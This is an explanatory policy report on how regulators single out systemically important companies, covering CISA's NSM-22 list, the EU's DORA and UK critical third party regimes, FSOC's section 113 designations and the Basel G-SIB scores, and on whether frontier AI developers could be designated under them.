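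It is unclear whether CISA ever finished the list. CISA's web page about NSM-22, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, announced that the agency had begun the work. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities*, lead agencies first had to submit draft plans for their sectors before the end of October 2024. CISA would then use the plans to write its first assessment of cross-sector risks, and use that assessment to develop the list.

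The Trump administration put NSM-22 under review the following March, and the wider planning effort stalled. In April 2026 Montgomery told Congress that the national plan promised for 2025 had not appeared, which left the 2013 plan as the latest final version. CISA could still have completed the list in secret, but there is no public sign that anyone has used it to direct help or that it has changed any regulator's decisions.

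CISA has since used another method to choose companies. In *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, Starks (2026) reported in November that the agency had picked about 100 infrastructure owners for talks on hardening their systems. An intergovernmental working group first identified companies whose functions mattered most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defense. CISA then compared those companies with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign adversaries seemed to value, including where hackers were positioning themselves for later attacks. Companies that appeared in both were called first. Starks does not mention the NSM-22 list, so this selection may replace that list or be separate from it.

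Requiring a company to appear on both lists is a reasonable way for a shrunken agency to prioritize its work, but it suits frontier AI less well. The six years of intelligence begin before most organizations used large AI models, so the older records will contain little about the companies that now build them. More importantly, the method selects for harm that an enemy would inflict. It could miss a developer that has attracted little interest from foreign governments but could do great damage through its own faulty update, for example by misleading thousands of customers.

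CISA intends to look beyond the 100. Andersen, its acting director, gave Starks the example of an important port, where CISA would need to talk to the operator and to the port's energy and telecommunications providers. CISA could also bring in an AI supplier if the operator depended on it and told CISA so.

### Reaching a supplier through its customers

Europe has gone further, at least for companies that supply the financial sector, such as cloud providers. Three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market. Montgomery told Congress that in October 2025 an internal fault in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) interrupted payment apps, airlines and telecommunications companies, and affected global banks. A bank regulator can order a bank to prepare for such an outage, but may have no power over the company where the fault occurs.

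The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European Supervisory Authorities designate "critical" providers of information and communications technology (ICT) to financial companies. The authorities cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) counts four criteria in the legislation:

- the effect on financial services if the provider suffered a large-scale failure, given the number and total assets of its financial customers
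- the systemic importance of those customers
- how far customers rely on the provider for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the provider

The European Supervisory Authorities collected data from the registers that financial companies must keep of their contracts for ICT services, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assess the providers in two steps. They first use numerical indicators, such as the share of financial companies that use a provider for important functions, to screen out the less significant providers, and then look more closely at the rest. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists systemic relevance, substitutability, concentration risks and the scope of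 services among the factors they considered.

According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, a provider then receives formal notice and has six weeks to submit a reasoned objection before the decision becomes final. Suppliers that serve only their own corporate group are among those exempt, as are financial companies that sell ICT services to other financial companies.

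The authorities published their first list on November 18, 2025, with 19 providers. It includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, along with data center operators and specialist financial technology companies. An overseer can now demand information from these companies, inspect them and fine them for refusing to cooperate. A provider may decline to follow the overseer's security recommendations if it explains why. But national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service, which puts pressure on providers to comply even without a direct order.

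Under the UK's critical third parties regime, created by the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes that a failure in, or disruption to, the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and kinds of financial companies that use them. It must also consult the financial regulators and give the supplier a chance to respond. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules that bind the supplier itself. If the supplier breaks them, the regulators can restrict or prohibit its sales to the financial sector.

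The UK has been slower to use its powers. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee was pressing it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

### Secrecy, duties and evidence

The American lists are secret because a ranking of the companies whose failure would hurt most would be useful to an attacker. The EU publishes its list, and the UK Treasury designates companies through regulations, which are public. Publication lets customers and lawmakers notice that an important supplier is missing. The order required the section 9 criteria to be consistent, but outsiders could not tell whether they were. Secrecy would also protect less for AI, since the leading developers are well known. The sensitive information is which power plant or hospital relies on which model, and a government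 could keep that confidential while publishing the developers' names.

Keeping a list of companies secret is easier to defend when the list is used only to direct help. Once being listed imposes burdens, a company needs to be given reasons it can contest, and its competitors will want to know why they were or were not included. The Solarium plan would have moved the United States toward a list that imposes burdens, but the plan failed, so CISA was left with a list it could use mainly to decide which companies to contact.

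DORA's registers may be its most useful part for AI policy. They let a supervisor see when many banks depend on one supplier, which no single bank can see for itself. CISA has to gather this kind of information through voluntary conversations, one port or utility at a time. But DORA's registers cover only finance, so they would reveal very little if hospitals and water companies came to depend on a model that banks rarely used.

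### Could an AI developer be designated now?

A developer that sells European banks access to its models could qualify under DORA. The law's definition of ICT services covers digital and data services supplied continuously through computer systems, which fits hosted AI models well. Whether the developer qualifies also depends on what the banks use the models for, which is harder to judge. A bank can manage for a week without a model that drafts emails, but losing one that screens payments for fraud or assesses loan applications could interrupt a function that supervisors regard as critical. Counting subscribers would not distinguish between these cases.

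Developers could also argue that they are easy to replace, since switching to a rival's model is usually simpler than moving years of data to another cloud. This is a fair point when one bank switches at its own pace. It is less convincing if the largest developer fails and hundreds of banks switch at once, because its rivals may not have enough spare computing capacity. Banks would also need time to retest any model that makes consequential decisions.

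A developer that sells its models through a cloud company could still be designated under DORA, which counts indirect reliance through subcontractors. But designation might seem less urgent, because AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models and are already on the EU list. The list included no company whose main business was developing such models. Overseeing the cloud company would do little about a fault in the model, though, because the cloud company may know little about how the developer trained it.

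The British test would be easier to apply to an AI developer, because it relies on the Treasury's judgment and has no numerical screen. The Treasury could act without waiting for several years of data to show reliance on the developer, provided it could explain the threat to financial stability. By January 2026, it had not designated any company.

Both regimes depend on a supplier providing a service. A bank can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own machines. The bank's copy will keep working if the developer goes bankrupt. But any flaw in the weights will also be in every other bank's copy, and the developer may have no contract with any of them for a supervisor to find.

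## How US regulators designate nonbank financial companies

European and British supervisors can designate a technology company because banks depend on it. In the US, the main designation power of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) covers only financial companies. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC place these companies under Federal Reserve supervision, but not an ordinary software supplier, however many banks rely on it. Section 113 is still the closest American precedent for singling out companies by name and imposing heavy duties on them. FSOC has rewritten its guidance on the section twice and proposed a third rewrite in March 2026, while the statutory test has stayed the same.

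### What section 113 requires

FSOC has used only the first of the two grounds for designation, "material financial distress" at the company. In its proposed guidance (Federal Register, 2026), FSOC interprets distress as imminent danger of insolvency or default. The second ground covers the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness and mix of the company's activities. This ground would suit AI better because it does not depend on the company running out of money, but there is no example of the evidence it would require.

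The U.S. Code requires FSOC to weigh ten considerations, which fall into a few groups:

- the company's finances, including its leverage (how much it has borrowed relative to its own capital), its off-balance-sheet exposures, its financial assets, and its liabilities, especially short-term funding
- its dealings with other significant financial companies
- its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and governments, and for low-income, minority or underserved communities in particular
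- the character of its business, including whether it owns assets or manages them for others
- how far existing regulators already oversee it

FSOC may add any other risk-related factor to the statutory list. The statute sets no weights or minimum score, so FSOC could designate a company that looks safe on most of the factors. The listed factors are clearly meant for lenders, insurers and fund managers. Concentration, interconnectedness and existing regulation would also apply to an AI developer, but most of the others would be little help in judging how dangerous its models are.

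Designating a company requires a two-thirds majority of FSOC's voting members, which is seven votes when all ten seats are filled. Members cannot delegate the decision to staff. They first vote on a proposed determination, which goes to the company with a written explanation. The company can then ask for a private hearing. A final determination requires a second vote with the same majority. In an emergency, FSOC can act without first giving the usual notice and hearing.

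FSOC can also investigate a company before deciding whether to designate it. The Office of Financial Research, a data office within the Treasury, can require the company to submit reports. If FSOC still cannot decide from those reports and other information, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine a US company solely to determine whether the company should be supervised. This power is useful because often only a supervisor would have the best evidence that a company needs supervision. An AI regulator without a similar power would have to judge unreleased models from whatever their developers chose to disclose.

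Once a company is under Federal Reserve supervision, FSOC must review the designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets either ground. The company can describe changes it is considering and get staff feedback on whether they would help, which gives it a way to negotiate its release. (A later section describes how the four designated companies lost the label.)

### The 85 percent test

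Section 113 applies to companies "predominantly engaged in financial activities." Under the definition reproduced by FindLaw, a company qualifies if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of either its consolidated revenues or its consolidated assets. The Federal Reserve's rule, in the eCFR, applies this test to each of the last two fiscal years and covers a company that met the threshold in either one.

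A frontier AI developer would easily fail this test. If it earned $30 billion, including $6 billion from banks, at most 20 percent of its revenue would count as financial, and the share would probably be much lower because selling a general-purpose model to a lender is a software business. Federal Reserve rules do treat some processing of financial data as a financial activity, so a company that built models only for banks would have a weaker case that it fails the test. The companies that train the largest models do not specialize in this way.

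The test can apply to part of a company, however. FSOC can consider a parent and its subsidiaries together and then designate any subsidiary that is itself a nonbank financial company. For example, it designated the finance arm of General Electric, which also made jet engines and power turbines. If an AI developer set up a large lending or insurance subsidiary, FSOC could designate that subsidiary. The statute also has an anti-evasion provision, which lets FSOC bring a company's financial activities, but not its other activities, under supervision if the company organizes itself to avoid section 113. The U.S. Code allows the Federal Reserve to make such a company put its financial activities into a separate holding company. In both cases, the developer's models would be supervised only if they were part of the financial business.

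FSOC can still study AI. One of its statutory purposes is to identify risks that arise "outside the financial services marketplace," and it can recommend legislation to Congress where no financial regulator has authority. At its July 15 meeting, the council heard about the work of its AI working group and four roundtables with industry, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). If FSOC concluded that banks depend dangerously on one developer, it could press bank regulators to act or ask Congress for new powers, but it could not designate the developer.

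### The 2012 process, stage by stage

The guidance attached to FSOC's rule of April 2012 set up three stages. The first was a numerical screen that FSOC could apply with public and regulatory data, without contacting anyone. A company advanced if it had at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and met any one of five further measures:

- $30 billion in outstanding credit default swaps on the company, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults
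- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in total debt
- total assets equal to 15 times its equity
- debt due within 12 months equal to 10 percent of its total assets

The two ratios left out "separate accounts," which insurers hold for particular customers. A company with $60 billion in assets and $4 billion in equity would meet the screen, because its assets are 15 times its equity. A company with $49 billion in assets would not, however much it had borrowed. FSOC therefore kept the right to examine a company that did not meet the screen if other facts made it look dangerous.

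The screen took little effort to apply and was fairly predictable, and its five measures captured different kinds of risk. If a company had large debts or derivative liabilities, others stood to lose money if it failed. If it had a high leverage ratio, a modest fall in asset prices could wipe out its capital. If it relied heavily on short-term borrowing, lenders could withdraw funding quickly. The screen only determined which companies regulators would examine more closely, not which were systemically important.

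In stage 2, staff studied the companies that had passed stage 1, mostly using information that the public or regulators already had. In stage 3, FSOC notified the company and collected information from it directly. The later stages used six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily others could replace the company's services) helped FSOC estimate the damage if the company got into trouble. Leverage, liquidity risk with maturity mismatch (borrowing for short periods to hold assets that pay back over long ones), and existing regulatory scrutiny helped it judge how vulnerable the company was to such trouble.

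FSOC then asked how distress would travel, and identified three channels:

1. **Exposure.** Creditors, trading partners and investors lose money because the company owes them money or they own its securities.
2. **Asset liquidation.** The company has to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and hurts others that hold similar assets.
3. **Critical function or service.** The company stops providing something that markets need and that nobody else can supply at a similar price and volume.

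The third channel is close to dependence risk and would describe a bank's reliance on an AI model well. The 2026 proposal keeps all three and lists a fourth, contagion, in which investors lose confidence in companies that merely resemble the one in trouble. Something similar could happen in AI if a serious failure in one model led customers to stop using others built the same way. None of the four channels covers a model that helps someone attack a target with no financial connection to the developer.

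### Four companies through the process

FSOC designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. Each had several hundred billion dollars in assets, so all four easily exceeded the $50 billion threshold. FSOC's harder task was to explain how their distress would spread.

GE Capital relied on commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing, and lent to many midsize businesses. If it failed, investors holding its paper could lose money and its borrowers could lose a source of credit. FSOC worried that the insurers' customers might cash in policies early and force the companies to sell large amounts of bonds. This argument was more contentious, because many policyholders face penalties or tax bills if they withdraw. FSOC's independent insurance expert voted against designating either Prudential or MetLife.

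The disagreement was partly about how to read the word "could" in the statute. FSOC reasoned that it should assume a company was in distress and assess what would follow. Critics replied that almost any large company looks dangerous when its collapse is assumed. MetLife later won in court on related grounds, and FSOC adopted the critics' position in its 2019 guidance.

### What each rewrite changed

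In December 2019, FSOC replaced the 2012 guidance. According to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019), it dropped the numerical screen and cut the three stages to two. It also added opportunities for companies to address risks before and after designation.

| Step | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
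| Numerical screen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stages of review | Three | Two | Two | Two |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No commitment | Required by the guidance | Removed | Restored |
| Likelihood of distress | No separate assessment | Added | Removed | Restored |
| Expected period for fixing a risk | None | None | None | 180 days |

Under the 2019 guidance, FSOC would first identify a risky product or practice and ask existing regulators to address it. It expected to consider individual companies only rarely, for example where no regulator had authority over the activity. One reason was competition. The CLS Blue Sky Blog explains that a designated company bears costs that undesignated rivals selling the same products avoid. In 2023 FSOC dropped the requirement to address activities before companies because it wanted to respond to a threat whatever its source. The 2026 proposal would restore that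 requirement and add a formal step in which FSOC writes to a regulator about a risk and asks for a written plan by a set date. FSOC still could not compel the regulator to adopt a good plan.

The 2019 guidance committed FSOC to designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. This is unusually hard to judge under section 113 because the Federal Reserve tailors its standards to a company after FSOC designates it, so FSOC has to estimate the cost of rules that do not exist yet. The 2026 proposal would partly solve this for companies that resemble banks by using the rules for banks with $250 billion in assets as a proxy, but there may be no sensible proxy for a company with an unusual business. Lawmakers designing an AI regime could avoid the problem by writing the duties before anyone decides which companies must bear them.

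**Likelihood of distress.** The benefit of a designation depends on how likely the company was to fail without it. In simplified form:

expected yearly benefit = (p₀ × H₀) − (p₁ × H₁)

Here p is the yearly chance of failure and H is the harm that failure would cause. A 0 marks values without designation, and a 1 marks values with it. Suppose failure would cost the economy $1 trillion either way, and supervision would cut the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The benefit would be $5 billion a year. If supervision instead cut the chance from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, the benefit would be $500 million a year. The benefit of a designation that cost $1 billion a year would exceed its cost only in the first case.

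So the result can depend on a small probability that nobody can measure well. FSOC proposes to estimate it from market prices, accounting models and past failures. Market prices are a weak guide because they tend to look most reassuring when investors are complacent. FSOC partly addresses this by assuming a period of general financial stress, and it says it would not have to find distress "reasonably likely." That makes the 2026 version less demanding than its opponents might fear, though a low estimate would still count against designation. The probability would be even harder to estimate for AI, because there are few past disasters to use as evidence.

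The main new step in the proposed company review is a 180-day period for dealing with material risks. At the end of a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and it would generally expect them to deal with the risks within that period. This is softer than a deadline because it is only an expectation, with an exception for necessary administrative procedures. If the risk remains, FSOC "may" take further steps.

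Giving a company a chance to fix a problem is reasonable, and it may reduce risk sooner than a long fight over designation would. But FSOC does not intend to name companies under review unless they announce it themselves. If a company satisfied FSOC at this stage, the public might never learn of the review, and outsiders could not judge whether the fix was adequate. An AI developer could also release a new model within 180 days, so the agreed steps might concern a system it had already replaced.

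The 2026 proposal would also add "impediments to economic growth and economic security" to FSOC's list of vulnerabilities and have FSOC consider whether financial regulation itself is too burdensome. FSOC would then have to treat excessive regulation as a possible source of instability, which it may be in some cases. But the change would also give a company under review a new argument against almost any costly requirement.

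### The proposal is not yet final

FSOC's members voted unanimously on March 25, 2026, to publish the proposal, according to U.S. Treasury (2026), and the comment period closed on May 14. At the July meeting, staff presented the comments and the council planned to "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance." *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions votes on a budget and earlier minutes at the September 29 meeting, but none on the guidance. FSOC appears not to have issued a final version by early December, which leaves the 2023 guidance in force.

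Financial trade groups largely support the change. In *IAA and Trades Support Proposed Interpretive Guidance*, the Investment Adviser Association and its allies argue that designation should be a last resort. They object that the 2023 guidance lowered the bar for a systemic threat and dropped the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of likely distress. They also complain that FSOC never explained how it weighs one vulnerability against another. This last complaint is fair, but the 2026 proposal does not resolve it, since it lists vulnerabilities without weights and calls each evaluation "highly fact-specific."

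Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, Public Citizen and Sierra Club oppose the proposal, arguing in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that it would make dangerous companies harder to designate. FSOC's own economic analysis partly supports them. In it, FSOC concedes that putting activities first and requiring a cost-benefit analysis may delay action against a threat that designation would address more effectively. FSOC thinks better-targeted decisions are worth the delay, but it has made no designations since 2014, so it is hard to argue that it has recently acted too hastily.

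### An audit overtaken by the next rewrite

In March 2024, a working group of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO) began reviewing whether FSOC's 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats to financial stability. The group interviewed FSOC officials and sent a questionnaire to member agencies. By the time it reported on July 30, 2026, FSOC had proposed to replace the guidance, and the auditors declined to conclude whether it was adequate.

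The auditors did record the designations committee's missed meetings, and suggested changing its charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review. This would make the rule match practice, but it would also remove the only regular occasion when the committee had to consider whether any company belonged on the list. Member agencies told the auditors that FSOC could do its job without the meetings. Those agencies were in effect assessing their own council, so their answers are weak evidence that it missed nothing.

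The auditors' review period covers almost all the time the 2019 guidance was in force and the first months of the 2023 guidance. FSOC designated no companies under either version. Supporters of either version can therefore claim it would have worked, since there is no completed case to test that claim.

### Criteria that change with the administration

FSOC's guidance is not binding law, but if FSOC departed from it in a particular case, it would have to acknowledge the change and give reasons. Since 2019, FSOC's own rules have also required it to seek public comment before amending the guidance. That requirement did not cover the separate 2023 framework, which contained FSOC's definition of a threat to financial stability, so FSOC could withdraw the definition more easily than the procedure in the guidance. The 2026 proposal would put both back into one document and extend the comment requirement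 to the definition.

These safeguards delay a new administration by months but do not stop it. Because the Treasury Secretary can veto any designation, a change of president quickly changes how FSOC is likely to use its power. The first Trump administration wrote the 2019 guidance, the Biden administration reversed its main features, and the second Trump administration proposed to restore them 28 months later. A company facing a review has good reason to draw out the process if an election is near.

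Regulators should keep some flexibility. The figures in the 2012 screen would have needed updating as markets grew, and a training compute threshold for AI would become outdated much faster. Congress is poorly suited to revising such numbers every year. But the rewrites since 2019 have mostly changed how severe a threat must be, whether its probability matters, and whether regulators must try lighter measures first. These are choices about how much risk the public should bear, and they don't require frequent technical adjustment. An AI statute could settle them and leave the measurements to an agency.

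The fund industry has drawn a similar conclusion. The Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) welcomes the proposed guidance and asks the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would require the council to consider alternatives before designating a company. If the bill passed, a later administration that preferred the 2023 approach would need Congress to restore it. Putting the criteria for classifying frontier AI in a statute would give developers and regulators the same stability, but it would also make bad criteria harder to change.

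## Scores and size cut-offs for banks

FSOC has not designated a company since 2014, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, publishes a new list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) every year. It released the latest one on November 25, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). The FSB can keep to this timetable because most of the work is arithmetic. Banks report a set of figures, supervisors apply a published formula, and a bank that scores above the cut-off goes on the list. US law uses a cruder method for most large banks, a cut-off in dollars of assets.

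### How the Basel score works

The formula comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets global banking standards. Its *Global systemically important banks* applies the score to the whole banking group, so a bank cannot lower its score by moving business into a subsidiary. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same figures get the same score. Supervisors therefore don't have to argue over small probabilities, an argument that FSOC's 2026 proposal would reopen.

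The Committee compares each bank with a sample made up of the 75 largest banks in the world, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. It uses 13 indicators in five categories. For each indicator:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

Multiplying by 10,000 expresses the share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total for an indicator scores 300 on it. A category's score is the average of its indicator scores, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores, so each category counts for 20 percent. In the substitutability category, two of the four indicators count half as much as the other two.

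A bank that scores at least 130 is a G-SIB. Its score places it in a "bucket" that determines how much extra capital it must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how likely they are to lose value).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

### A worked score

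Suppose a bank has total exposures of €1.5 trillion, and all the banks in the sample have €100 trillion between them. Its share is 1.5 percent, so it scores 150 for size. The other indicators work the same way.

| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 150 | 150 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 130; liabilities 110 | 120 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with financial companies 120; liabilities to them 140; securities outstanding 160 | 140 |
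| Substitutability | Assets in custody 1,500; payments 1,200; underwriting 500; trading volume 400 | 500 (capped) |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives 400; hard-to-value assets 200; trading and available-for-sale securities 180 | 260 |

The overall score is (150 + 120 + 140 + 500 + 260) ÷ 5 = 234. That puts the bank in bucket 2. If it has €600 billion in risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra €9 billion in capital.

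In the substitutability category, underwriting and trading volume each carry half weight, so together they count as one indicator with a score of 450. The category average is (1,500 + 1,200 + 450) ÷ 3 = 1,050, but the Committee caps the category score at 500. Without the cap, the bank would score 344 overall and be in bucket 3.

The Committee added the cap after finding in 2013 that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (holding securities on behalf of clients). The cap is an awkward fix because a bank above it can take on more of the world's payments without raising its score in that category, even though the category covers the services where customers would find the bank hardest to replace. The Committee has said it would look for another method so that it could remove the cap.

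Because the formula uses shares, it also measures a bank's importance only relative to other banks. If every bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change. The method is good at ranking banks in a given year, but it cannot show whether the whole industry has become more dangerous. Any share-based score for AI developers would have the same limitation.

### Where judgment comes in

Supervisors can override the result by adding a bank that scores below 130 or moving a bank to a different bucket, but the Committee expects such cases to be rare. Supervisors must support an override with documented, verifiable evidence about the damage the bank's failure would do.

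The rules also account for possible favoritism. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a lower capital requirement than to propose a higher one. The reverse is true for other countries' supervisors, since they might want to burden a foreign competitor. The FSB and national authorities make the final decisions after consulting the Committee. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* explains that a bank may therefore be in a bucket that does not match its score.

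The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4. BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3, and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down to bucket 1. No bank is in bucket 5. The Basel Committee set the thresholds so that this bucket would start out empty and discourage the largest banks from growing into it. If a bank does reach it, the Committee will add another bucket above.

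### The American asset line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 automatically applied tougher federal standards, including stress tests and liquidity requirements, to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in total assets. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. It still required periodic stress tests for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for them where it saw a need. The Fed used this discretion sparingly. Its 2019 "tailoring" rule sorted large banks into four categories and gave most banks in that range the mildest requirements.

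Supporters of the change argued that a regional bank that takes deposits and lends to local businesses is very different from a Wall Street trading firm, and that compliance was costing such banks money they could have lent. Even Barney Frank, one of the two lawmakers the 2010 act is named after, came to think $50 billion was too low. Opponents replied that several midsize banks could get into trouble at the same time, especially if they had made the same bets. They also doubted that the Fed would use its discretion if the industry pressed it not to.

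Economic growth explains only a little of the increase. If Congress had tied the $50 billion threshold to the size of the US economy, it would have reached about $70 billion by 2018. The rest of the increase reflected a different view of which banks were dangerous.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tested that view. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged Congress to raise the size cut-off in 2015, when the bank had about $40 billion in assets. The bank then grew quickly on deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

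SVB had about $209 billion in assets, below the main cut-off of $250 billion. Two days after it closed, federal officials used an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. The government therefore treated SVB as systemically important when it failed, although the law had not automatically classified it that way while it was open. SVB would also have scored far below the Basel formula's cut-off of 130, because its share of global banking was tiny.

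The Federal Reserve published its own review in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed SVB's managers first. He also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and acted too slowly on the ones they identified. He also blamed the Fed's tailoring rule and a shift toward less assertive supervision, which he said had lowered standards and made supervisors more hesitant.

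The old rules would have subjected SVB to a full liquidity requirement, which makes a bank hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. By the estimate in Barr's review, SVB would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on before the run. But SVB might well have passed the Fed's 2022 stress test, because the test assumed that interest rates would fall.

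Critics of Barr's reading blame supervision. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, called for an independent review in June 2023 and announced its first findings in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). The review, by the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences, attributed Silicon Valley Bank's failure to a "culture of risk aversion" and diffuse decision-making among Fed supervisors, not to deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. It found that staff knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Bowman said they had known for at least nine months before the bank failed, EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*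 (2026) reports.

Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that these findings are preliminary and reassess three earlier government reviews. Before the findings came out, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reported doubts about the investigator's promise of "facts, not politics." Appel (2026) replied to the findings in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, arguing that decisions by the Fed's own board had made the failure possible. Neither official was neutral, since Bowman had voted for the 2019 tailoring rule and Barr had helped shape the Dodd-Frank Act as a Treasury official.

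The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Supervisors can know about a problem for nine months and still hesitate to act, particularly if the bank has broken no rule. If Fed staff really are too cautious to confront a bank on their own judgment, that is a reason for more automatic requirements and does little to support a higher size cut-off.

SVB's growth was a separate problem. Its assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, but the Fed averaged a bank's assets over four quarters before moving it into a stricter category, and then gave it time to comply. As a result, SVB would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024. Averaging prevents a brief spike in assets from moving a bank into a stricter category, but it can also leave a fast-growing bank under rules meant for a smaller one.

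### Dressing up for the end of the year

Most figures in the Basel score are measured on the last day of a bank's financial year. A bank can therefore shrink certain activities in December and let them grow back in January, a practice called window dressing.

The invented bank shows why this is tempting. Its score of 234 is five points too high for bucket 1. Its derivatives have a notional value of €24 trillion, out of €600 trillion for the sample. (Notional value is the face amount used to calculate payments, and is much larger than the money at risk.) If the bank cuts its notional value by 20 percent at year-end and nothing else changes, its derivatives indicator falls from 400 to about 323 and its overall score falls to 229, which moves it into bucket 1, where it needs €3 billion less capital.

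Real banks do something similar. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. They compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a bucket threshold with 55 that were above one or far away. Only the first group had much to gain from a small reduction in their scores. If the scoring system caused window dressing, these banks should have increased it when the capital requirements took effect in 2016.

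Before 2016, banks just below a threshold and banks in the comparison group both cut their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end, compared with the quarters on either side. Afterward, the cuts by banks just below a threshold grew to more than 20 percent in 2019, while the other group's behavior hardly changed. After controlling for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate the extra reduction at 8 percentage points. This is roughly €30 trillion in notional value, or 5 percent of the global market, and about half the year-end decline. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a shorter account of the same work, gives a range of 3 to 5 percent.

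This is convincing evidence because year-end holidays and other accounting rules affect both groups, and there is no obvious reason for them to start affecting one group more in 2016. By the end of the period, in 2020 and 2021, the gap between the groups was about 5 percentage points and no longer statistically significant. The results for repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, were in the same direction but weaker.

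Other researchers have found the same pattern using different comparisons. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, studied large international banks over eight years and found that G-SIBs cut their exposures at year-end about twice as strongly as other banks. G-SIBs differ from other banks in many ways, so this result alone does not show that the scores caused the larger cuts. An earlier study of European banks, summarized by Naylor and colleagues, estimated that window dressing lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, including three that avoided the G-SIB list altogether.

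The practice also affects banks that do not take part. Because scores are shares of a total, a bank that keeps its business steady gets a higher score when its rivals shrink theirs. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (2022) warns that this can distort the ranking of banks, and that customers may find some services harder to get at year-end.

Supervisory judgment may limit some of this window dressing. Banks just above a threshold did much less of it than those just below. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expect supervisors to move them back up if they fall below the threshold, so they see no point in giving up the business. If so, the power to override a formula can deter gaming even when supervisors rarely use it.

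In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed scoring banks on their average values over the year instead of their values on a single day. A bank would then have to keep its business smaller for months to get the same benefit, which would cost it much more. The Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023), the version of the standard due to take effect in January 2027, does not include the change.

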